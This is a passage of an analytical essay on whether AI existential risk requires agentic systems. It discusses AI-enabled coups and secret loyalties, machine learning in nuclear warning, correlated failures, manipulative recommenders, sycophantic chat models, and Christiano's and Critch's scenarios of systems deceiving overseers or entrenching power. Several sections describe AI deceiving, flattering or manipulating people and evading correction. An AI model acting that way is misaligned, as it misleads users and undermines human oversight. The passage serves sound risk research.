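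Bostrom describes a similar system as a possible defence against black balls. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress permanently. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his argument, points out that Bostrom claims mass surveillance would be necessary only against a biological weapon so powerful that one use could kill billions. But a government that had built the system for that purpose could use it for others.

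Ćirković adds that surveillance might create some of the enemies it is supposed to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Her suffering during China's Cultural Revolution turns her against humanity, and she invites aliens to invade. If oppression radicalises people in this way, more surveillance would enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would lead to demands for still more surveillance. The example is fictional, and Ćirković calls for research on how often this happens.

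A regime that can watch everyone still needs people to make arrests, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and regimes have fallen when soldiers refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions then adopt. Or a small group could have exclusive access to capabilities that help it seize power, such as planning or hacking.

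Most of these systems would have to keep acting as the situation changed. A machine that replaces an army, for example, must decide where to go next. As a ruler automates more of the obedience he needs, he depends more on competent sequential agents and less on people who might turn on him or die. Permanent dictatorship therefore partly supports the likelihood claim. Ordinary classifiers could entrench a regime for decades, but it would still need human enforcers and successors, so it could still split or collapse. Agents that carried out a dead founder's orders could give it a better chance of lasting. Even then, the harm would come from people's intentions, and a safety programme that made agents perfectly obedient would make it worse.

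### Whether misuse is a failure of the system

A defender of the strict claim could argue that none of these cases count because the systems worked. A classifier that correctly identifies dissidents has made no error, and neither has a design tool that produces what its user asked for. If the claim covers only failures of machine learning systems, evidence of misuse by terrorists or dictators can't refute it.

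Whether a system has failed depends on whose intentions count. If an attacker uses a clever request to get help from a chat model despite its safeguards, the model's developers will call that a failure. The same help from an equally capable model that another company released without safeguards is normal operation. On the narrow reading, then, only the first attack could count against the strict claim, although the victims, the weapon and the contribution of machine learning would be the same in both. A company could therefore place its product outside the claim by never trying to make it safe.

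It is more useful to attribute a catastrophe to machine learning if it would not have happened without the system's contribution, whether or not the system did what someone wanted. This definition includes misuse. The narrow reading, which excludes misuse, still suits arguments that concern only unintended behaviour, such as Carlsmith's.

Counting misuse also changes agents' share of the total risk, which is what the likelihood claim is about. Suppose agents that act against everyone's intentions contribute 10 percentage points of existential risk, people who misuse non-agentic tools contribute 6, and all other non-agentic routes contribute 2. Agents then account for 10 of 18 points, or about 56 per cent, if misuse counts, and 10 of 12, or about 83 per cent, if it doesn't. A terrorist or dictator who uses an agent to do what a tool could not would add to the agents' share, even if the agent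 followed its instructions exactly.

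## Large harms from ordinary deep learning systems

A deep learning system with no goals can cause a disaster even if no terrorist or dictator misuses it, because it can give a wrong answer that people act on in good faith. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give a general reason to expect such disasters. Engineers don't understand how a trained network reaches its answers, and systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects, which could be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. Grace and Young also give the reply that these harms need not be large enough to threaten humanity.

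Whether the reply holds depends on how much damage an error can do before anyone notices, whether the system adapts when people try to correct it, and whether people can repair the damage. Most of these errors are capability failures, so the system has no skill or motive to resist correction. An error could still do enormous damage if one very important decision depended on it, if it occurred in thousands of places at once, or if it slightly influenced billions of people.

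### A false warning in nuclear command

Early on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. According to a reconstruction by Chatham House, a London research institute, he checked the readings from other satellites, which agreed with the warning. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach that rating in those conditions. Bad weather ruled out a visual check. By later estimates, the Soviet command had eight to 15 minutes for all its checks.

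Petrov reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds at 50/50. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. Sunlight reflected off cloud tops had triggered the satellites' launch warning.

The warning system predated modern machine learning, but it gave a wrong answer with high confidence in conditions its designers had not foreseen, as a neural network might. Petrov, an engineer, had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and he was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes his later remark that nobody would have objected if he had passed the warning on.

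It is less clear how close the world came to war. The warnings may have gone to the Soviet general staff automatically, and the staff already knew that the satellites were unreliable. Chatham House also reports that the Soviet Union probably planned to launch only once an attack was under way, not on a warning alone. But Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack for two years. Earlier that month, their forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they mistook for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people on board.

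### Machine learning in missile warning

The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes what machine learning could add. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect abnormal readings from a broken sensor. Programs like these could have caught some past false alarms.

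Accurate launch detection would not prevent every false alarm. In 1995 Russia went on high alert after its radar detected a rocket that Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. The launch was real, but people misinterpreted it. Agahi warns that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge them.

A more accurate system could even make a mistaken war more likely. Suppose an old system raises one false alarm a year, and commanders know its record so well that they would launch in response to only one false alarm in a thousand. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 per cent a year. A neural network reduces false alarms to one a century, but commanders come to trust it and would launch in response to one false alarm in five. The yearly chance becomes

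0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002,

or 0.2 per cent, which is twice as high. Their trust would be unjustified even though the network is a hundred times better. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year and the network never misses one, only one alarm in 11 is real.

There is some evidence that people trust machines in this way. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in an emergency followed a robot into further danger. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave identification tasks to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. An officer who has taken a short training course may therefore be a worse check than Petrov was, although a survey of the public is weak evidence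 of how officers on duty would behave.

*Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that engineers have little data on which to train and test such systems. A network that does well in simulations may still fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data in ways that stay hidden until a crisis.

The 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran may offer a more direct lesson, though the facts are incomplete. On 28 February, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Agahi presents the strike as a case of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, but according to Arab News, the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike.

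### What governments have promised

In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, the US treasury secretary announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. India endorsed human control over nuclear use in October 2026 (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

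The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further and demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this principle into practice. The resolution passed 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it isn't legally binding and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to RSIS, Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first.

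Most of the national promises concern who decides to launch. A classifier that detects missiles and reports to a human officer would comply with them, but it could still give a false report, which is the danger Petrov faced. The British and French wording is better because it covers all actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as those that carry it out.

The promises also leave "human control" undefined. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang asks for a shared definition, so that the US and China can't use the same words for different degrees of automation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A useful safeguard might require an independent radar reading before anyone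 treats a satellite warning as an attack.

Governments may also have reasons to weaken human control. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If they are right, a government in a confrontation might gain by giving machines a larger role in nuclear decisions, even if it had earlier promised to keep humans in control.

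### The same error in many places

Nuclear warning systems are dangerous because so much depends on one report. A system can also do great harm when less depends on each output, if it fails everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a program to set drug doses, and at each hospital the program fails on 1 per cent of days. On average, ten hospitals have a failure each day.

If the failures are independent, the number of hospitals that fail each day stays close to ten. More than 20 fail on the same day only about once every two years, and more than 50 essentially never do, so neighbouring hospitals can take the affected patients. If all the hospitals use the same program and it always fails everywhere at once, nothing goes wrong on 99 per cent of days, but on the other three or four days a year all 1,000 hospitals fail and no neighbour can help. Each hospital's record looks the same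 in both cases, so an inspector who visits only one hospital can't tell the cases apart.

A small shared fault is enough to make hospitals fail simultaneously. Suppose nine tenths of each hospital's failures have local causes and one tenth come from a fault in the program they all use. The shared fault then occurs on 0.1 per cent of days, so all 1,000 hospitals fail together about once every three years.

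Buying programs from different suppliers may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. A hospital that checked one model's answer against another's would therefore miss many errors. The comparison used leaderboard questions and a task of screening job applicants, so the rate in hospitals or power stations could be quite different.

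Systems can also fail together without being copies of one another, if each reacts to what the others do. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two US market regulators, describes how the crash developed. A fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large companies. It was set to make up 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume and so made the program sell faster. As prices fell, other automated traders withdrew from the market, and some shares briefly sold for a cent.

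None of these programs had to look ahead or intend a crash. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in that market, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. People could undo most of the crash because trades are entries in a record.

### Whether ordinary safeguards would be enough

Ngo considered the related danger that society might come to depend so heavily on services such as the internet or the electricity grid that their failure would be a global catastrophe. Running each service with a single AI system might be efficient, but then one bug or virus could disable it everywhere. Ngo thought normal mechanisms would handle this, because the problem is predictable and many people mistrust AI and doubt that it is robust.

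The flash crash supports his view. The exchange already had the automatic pause that stopped the fall, and regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares within weeks. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives mixed support. The security company sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and disrupting hospitals. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. CrowdStrike had not been sending this kind of update to a few customers first, which is a normal safeguard. Society recovered anyway, and the company then adopted the safeguard.

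Ngo's argument from mistrust is weaker. In the hospital example with a small common fault, staff would typically see about a thousand days without a general failure, and by then many would have stopped practising the manual method. Mistrust also doesn't always slow adoption where the stakes are highest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI has begun to be integrated into nuclear systems before the guardrails are ready, and calls for every nuclear state to review its safeguards.

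His conclusion could be wrong if a fault destroyed the means of repairing it. Engineers need telephones and computers to restart a power grid, and both need power. If a shared program damaged large transformers across several continents, replacing them could take years, and many people could die for lack of clean water, food and medicine. But the program would not interfere with repairs, and communities that had never depended on it would keep their farms and tools. Such a failure would be existential only if the survivors could not rebuild even over centuries, and nobody has shown how a fault in a shared program could cause that.

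### Recommenders that change their audience

The worry about recommender systems, which seldom cause a sudden failure, is that they slightly alter what billions of people see, want and believe. How they do so depends on the time horizon over which engineers train them to optimize.

Suppose a recommender can show a viewer either a gardening video or a conspiracy video each evening. The viewer clicks on gardening videos 60 per cent of the time, and watching them doesn't change her tastes. At first she clicks on conspiracy videos 40 per cent of the time, but each one she is shown raises that figure by 2 percentage points, up to 90 per cent. Over 100 evenings, the expected numbers of clicks are

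gardening: 100 × 0.6 = 60

conspiracy: 26 × 0.65 + 74 × 0.9 ≈ 84,

where 0.65 is the average for the first 26 evenings, while her tastes are still changing. A system trained on the next click shows gardening videos, because 60 per cent is more than 40. A system trained on total clicks over 100 evenings accepts fewer clicks at first in order to create a viewer who is easier to please.

Only the second system takes its effect on the viewer into account, so it makes sequential decisions in the full sense. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deployed it. They also chose a set of preference changes that they considered safe, such as those that would have happened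 without the recommender's interference, and penalised recommenders for causing changes outside that set. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still attracted engagement.

Those experiments used simulated users, so they show that the incentive exists and that engineers can reduce it, but not how far real people's tastes would move. It is also hard to say which changes are safe, since a person who discovers opera through a recommender might be glad that their tastes changed.

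A next-click system can still do harm, because it favours whatever people already click on. It may even appear to work around correction. If a platform bans videos about miracle cures, the next round of training will favour whichever remaining videos get the most clicks, and these may be about miracle diets. The platform's staff may have to make similar corrections many times, even though the system isn't trying to evade the ban.

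### What experiments on feeds have found

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to test the effects of its recommenders during the 2020 US election. For three months, a randomly chosen group from 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users saw posts in order of time instead of the usual ranking. This group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation or the other main attitudes they measured. Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its ranking may have been less harmful than normal during the study.

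Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects on political attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. People's feelings toward the opposing party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when they saw less anti-democratic and hostile content, and cooled by a similar amount when they saw more of it.

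Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned about 5,000 US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, such as immigration and crime. Switching the ranking off produced no comparable shift back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off.

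Some of the algorithm's influence remained in people's own lists of accounts after the algorithm was gone. This is the most troubling result for anyone who thinks people can simply turn a harmful system off. The changes were modest, though, and none of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether the effects would grow over ten years or fade.

Small average effects can matter in a close contest. In an election with 100 million voters, if one voter in 200 switches from one candidate to the other, those 500,000 votes change the gap between the candidates by a million. The candidate who would otherwise have lost could win and start a war. But voters can usually remove that candidate later, and other influences on voters push in other directions. Damage that accumulates across many institutions at once is a separate, slower danger.

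### Chat models that agree too much

A chat model can influence people by telling them what they want to hear. Developers often train chat models on users' ratings of single answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to flatter without planning beyond the answer it is writing.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then compared agreeable answers with more critical ones in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to the agreeable version became about a quarter more convinced that they were right and about a tenth less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more and were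 more willing to use it again. The experiment measured responses straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show how many relationships ended.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports largely null results from a longer trial, which assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The conversations differed in whether they used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and in whether they covered personal matters. These differences had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it couldn't compare using one with not using one.

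An AI system that does not try to preserve itself can still be hard to remove if people are attached to it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable, then began to withdraw the update within days, which the model did nothing to prevent. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether in August, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers. Such attachment would matter more if a model gave dangerous advice that its users liked, although a company or government that was alarmed enough could still switch it off.

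### Whether people could recover

There is a strong case that harms from ordinary systems stay recoverable. A faulty classifier doesn't copy itself to other computers, hide evidence of its errors or bargain with its owners. Serious errors hurt people, which gives others a reason to look for the cause. Operators can restore an earlier version or do the work by hand, as they did in 2024. An error also affects only the decisions that people have connected to the system, so some regions and institutions will usually be unaffected. Carlsmith doubts that people would fail to contain a system that doesn't seek power, and his doubt applies to every case in this section except nuclear war.

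Nuclear escalation is an exception to the rule because the harm can happen before anyone corrects the error. A missile can cross from one continent to another in about half an hour, and nobody can recall it, so an officer who discovers a sensor fault an hour later can't stop the strike. The classifier also doesn't need any power of its own, because states have already built the weapons and planned how to use them. In 1983 the two superpowers had more than 59,000 warheads between them. A 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a full Soviet attack would kill between 35 and 77 per cent of Americans, not counting any deaths from retaliation.

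Even a nuclear war may fall short of an existential catastrophe. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine*, modelled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Nearly 3 billion would survive, some of them in countries such as Australia where farming would continue. The estimate depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated a smaller war and found that far less soot would reach that height than earlier work had assumed, so there would be little lasting cooling. Survivors might still fail to rebuild, but that would need a further explanation.

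If a misread sensor started a war that ended humanity, the case would refute the strict claim. It would also count against the wide claim, since the commanders would have been trying to defend a country or punish an enemy, and extinction would serve neither goal. But an analyst would first have to show that the war would not have happened without machine learning, because older warning systems also raise false alarms and a better one might have prevented the war.

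The effect on the likelihood claim is much smaller. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. If errors by machine-learned warning systems accounted for a tenth of that risk, they would contribute a risk of 1 in 10,000, about a thousandth of what Carlsmith assigned to power-seeking agents by 2070. These numbers are guesses, and AI may have changed the nuclear risk since 2020. But it would have to raise that risk enormously before false warnings were about as likely as agents to cause an existential catastrophe.

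## Slow loss of human control without a single agent

People might lose control of their future through thousands of ordinary decisions to let a machine do a job. None of these decisions would look like a disaster, whereas a false missile warning or a faulty software update is a single event whose cause survivors can look for. If this loss of control could happen without any system trying to gain control, safety research on power-seeking would not prevent it.

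### Getting what people can measure

The best-known account is part one of Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Its starting point is that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can test which messages work on him, but it can't learn this way how to help him decide whether electing Alice would produce the society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it gives easily measured goals an advantage over what people actually care about.

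Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. If the police prevent a tenth of the crimes, reports fall from 5,000 to 4,500. If they make reporting so tedious that only 40 per cent of victims do it, reports fall to 4,000 but the amount of crime stays the same. A system that searches for the lowest number of reports will recommend making reporting tedious over preventing crime.

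People can fix this by surveying victims directly, and Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. But as society grows more complex, people will need machine learning to design the fixes too, and it will again optimize for something measurable. Advisers may manipulate investors into thinking that their money is changing the world. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error, and people lose any real ability to influence where society goes. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they will be getting richer for much of the time.

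Part two of the essay is about systems that seek influence. Like deceptively aligned planners, they would behave well in training, and they would keep making themselves useful afterward. They would stop cooperating during a war or a serious cyberattack, when society might be too dependent on automation to survive its failure. Because part two is about agents, people looking for a catastrophe without agents usually cite part one.

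### What Christiano meant

Ngo, who discussed the essay with Christiano in 2020 and 2021, had taken part one to be about narrow systems that each pursue a simple metric. He found this implausible. To learn extortion by trial and error, a system would need feedback months later about which methods led to arrest. Police software that hid its own failures would also have to keep independent surveys from revealing them. Ngo thought this would take reasoning about as general as a person's. But a system that could reason so generally could also learn a vague goal such as "prevent crime", as people do from a few words, so it wouldn't be limited to measurable goals.

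Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. The systems in both parts understand the world in detail and pursue goals. The developers, not the systems, work by trial and error, because they don't understand how the systems work and can only keep the ones whose results look good. He added that if "agent" covers anything that steers the future, then he was talking about agents, and he agreed that reasoning without agency isn't concerning. Under that definition, part one isn't a counterexample to the strict claim.

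They also disagreed about what counts as steering. Ngo offered Facebook's news feed as a system that weakly steers the future, toward political polarisation, without being an agent. Christiano thought it did so only in the sense that a toaster steers the world toward more toast. If a feed polarises people only because anger attracts clicks, a more capable feed need not polarise them more. A system that chose posts for their long-term effect on polarisation would get better at it as its predictions improved. Christiano considered A/B testing, in which a company tries different versions on different users and keeps the one with the best results, much closer to steering. This suggests that a company that tests and adjusts its feed for years could steer society even if each version only ranks posts. Experiments on feeds have found modest effects, but they were too short to show whether this would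 happen.

Ngo also asked why people couldn't just replace bad systems with better ones. Developers need feedback they can collect quickly and easily to train a system, but they can use evidence that takes much more time and effort to gather when deciding whether to keep it. Thousands of academics might spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. Since the systems would never have trained on the results, they would have had little chance to learn to fool the academics.

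Christiano expected the two sorts of evidence to differ less. A month-long task is about 2.6 million times as long as a one-second task, but a two-year task is only 24 times as long as a month-long one. If training can cover tasks from a second to a month, systems may well apply what they learned to tasks of up to two years. People could keep working on the problem and still fail, because change might become so fast that they had only a few years to solve it. Their eventual attempt to replace the systems might fail, or they might see nothing wrong because they could no longer tell what was happening.

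Both endings seem to require capable systems that resist or deceive people, so they bring back the dangers of long-term planning. Without resistance, the scenario requires people to overlook an enormous loss for a very long time. Christiano did not claim that this was inevitable. He put the chance that developers could give systems good motives, if they really tried, at between 25 and 75 per cent.

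### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario driven mainly by competition. Technology firms sell software that advises managers. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another in materials, construction and robots, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

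At first, people receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, and harm is hard to prove in court while consumers are doing so well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies' facilities and can't shut them down. The companies keep using up or destroying farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer live.

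Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another banks automate themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues if someone interferes with one participant and it makes little difference who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and anyone can take the lead. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it. Similarly, shutting down one company in the production web would leave the competitive pressure that created it. Critch therefore wants to reduce that pressure as well as give AI systems better goals.

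A small calculation shows how much depends on the strength of the pressure. Suppose automated companies make up 1 per cent of an economy and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 3 per cent. They reach half the economy after t years, where

(1.20 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ = 99,

which gives about 30 years. Nobody has to intend this. If the automated companies grow by only 4 per cent a year, it takes about 475 years, which is plenty of time to change the rules.

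One reader objected that Critch's story assumes a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for decades, and customers may object to automation. Ngo made a similar point about Christiano's essay, noting that the biggest technology companies had huge cash reserves and that governments heavily regulate finance, health care and education. He also doubted that fear of falling behind China put much pressure on the United States. That doubt looks weaker now, since *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes keeping the lead in AI as a priority of the current US administration.

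Another reader thinks that the biggest problems do concern agency and that the story distracts from them. The story partly supports this view, since it begins with a new planning algorithm and its companies end up defending their factories. In a faster version, automated organisations send armed drones to get heads of state to cooperate. These companies and organisations are competent sequential agents, so the production web doesn't refute the strict claim. Critch is still right that making one of them safe might not change the outcome.

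His "flash war" depends less on machine agents. Two countries each promise to annihilate the other if attacked, and a faulty detection system falsely reports an attack. Everyone dies, whether a machine orders the retaliation or human officers follow their instructions. Better detection would help, and so would removing the threats that make a single error fatal.

### Harms that weaken society together

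Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that an existential catastrophe need not be one decisive event. In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into war.

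The main idea is that harms can make one another worse, so that assessing each separately underestimates the danger. Suppose d units of new damage to institutions occur each year, and society repairs a fraction r of all existing damage. The total then settles at

d ÷ r.

If new damage d is 2 and the repair rate r is 0.5, total damage settles at 4. If AI doubles the new damage, the total settles at 8. If AI instead causes so much distrust that the repair rate falls to 0.2, it settles at 10. If both happen, it settles at 20. If an ordinary crisis will bring down any society whose damage is above 15, this society would survive one after either change alone but not after both.

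Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply explains well how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and the world's economies did recover from the pandemic. A global collapse would leave no unaffected region to send help, but survivors might still rebuild on their own.

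Her hypothesis is still closer to a counterexample than the production web is. Ordinary systems that rank posts, recognise faces or trade shares could cause much of the weakening. The networks that launch the cyberattack in her scenario have some agentic abilities, but human hackers or a solar storm could cut off the power instead. However, the hypothesis lacks a reason to think that humanity would never recover.

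### Why institutions respond to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why a loss of human control could be permanent. Economies, states and cultures now mostly serve people, though imperfectly, partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

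In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Companies pay people to work and then compete for their money, so production tends to follow what people want. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people lose their main source of income and with it most of their influence over what companies produce.

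States depend on their citizens for taxes, administration and soldiers. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave many governments a reason to build schools and extend the vote. This need is weaker in countries that live on oil revenue. Their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. People can be comfortable and still have little power, as in Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

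Culture has depended on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. This limited the damage a destructive ideology could do, since communities that adopted it lost out to others. AI systems that write, recommend and read content could sustain such an ideology without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and other companies' models can now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

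Competition gives companies and governments a reason to replace people with AI even if they would prefer not to. This shift can begin before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to take over translation has less reason to learn it, and a firm has less reason to train her, so there are fewer good human translators to compete with AI once it can translate well.

People could gradually lose influence through the combined effect of their requests to AI systems, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked. The main difference from power-seeking is that no system has to disobey anyone.

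### Why the loss might be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared the money, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from people's wages and spending. A nationwide strike could quickly bring it to negotiate. If it later gets 90 per cent from AI companies and pays everyone an income, a strike threatens at most 10 per cent of its revenue, while the government can threaten everyone's income. *Position* urges legislators to pass its proposed tax before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens. Acting early would help only if the law also gave citizens a lasting way to enforce their claim to the money.

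Bad governments have also needed soldiers and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Machines could remove that check, as in an AI-supported dictatorship, and a government might predict and prevent protests. Laws written by AI systems could become too complicated for people to challenge without help from other AI systems. People might remain rich, or they might be unable to afford land and energy that machines could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually lead to extinction.

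The argument explains why recovery would be hard, but permanent disempowerment requires more. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they will lose it for good. People could have little influence and still have a realistic way to regain it, such as a constitution they can enforce or control over the power supply. As with a dictatorship, the loss would also have to be worldwide. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives plausible reasons to expect each safeguard to weaken, but does not estimate the chance that all of them would fail.

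Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the share of widely consumed culture that people create, which would also help people notice a gradual loss of control early. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, even in the narrower case of military systems. Without one, an army could give up authority in steps too small for anyone to object to.

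*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a definition for one person who relies on an AI adviser. It measures disempowerment as

V(alone) − V(now).

V(alone) is how well the person could have achieved her original goals without the adviser, and V(now) is how well she can expect to achieve them given the adviser's current influence on her. If a shopkeeper could have kept 70 per cent of her customers on her own but can now expect to keep 50 per cent, the loss is 20 percentage points. This is a loss in her ability to reach the same goals. The paper leaves cases where the adviser changes her goals for later work.

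People may lose influence through AI advice before AI systems can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are efficient, but the assistant's judgements replace those of the people in them, a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody chose. A chat model that only answers questions could contribute to this. But an official advised by a chat model can still refuse to act on the advice, so the government still depends on her unless machines do her job.

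### What critics say

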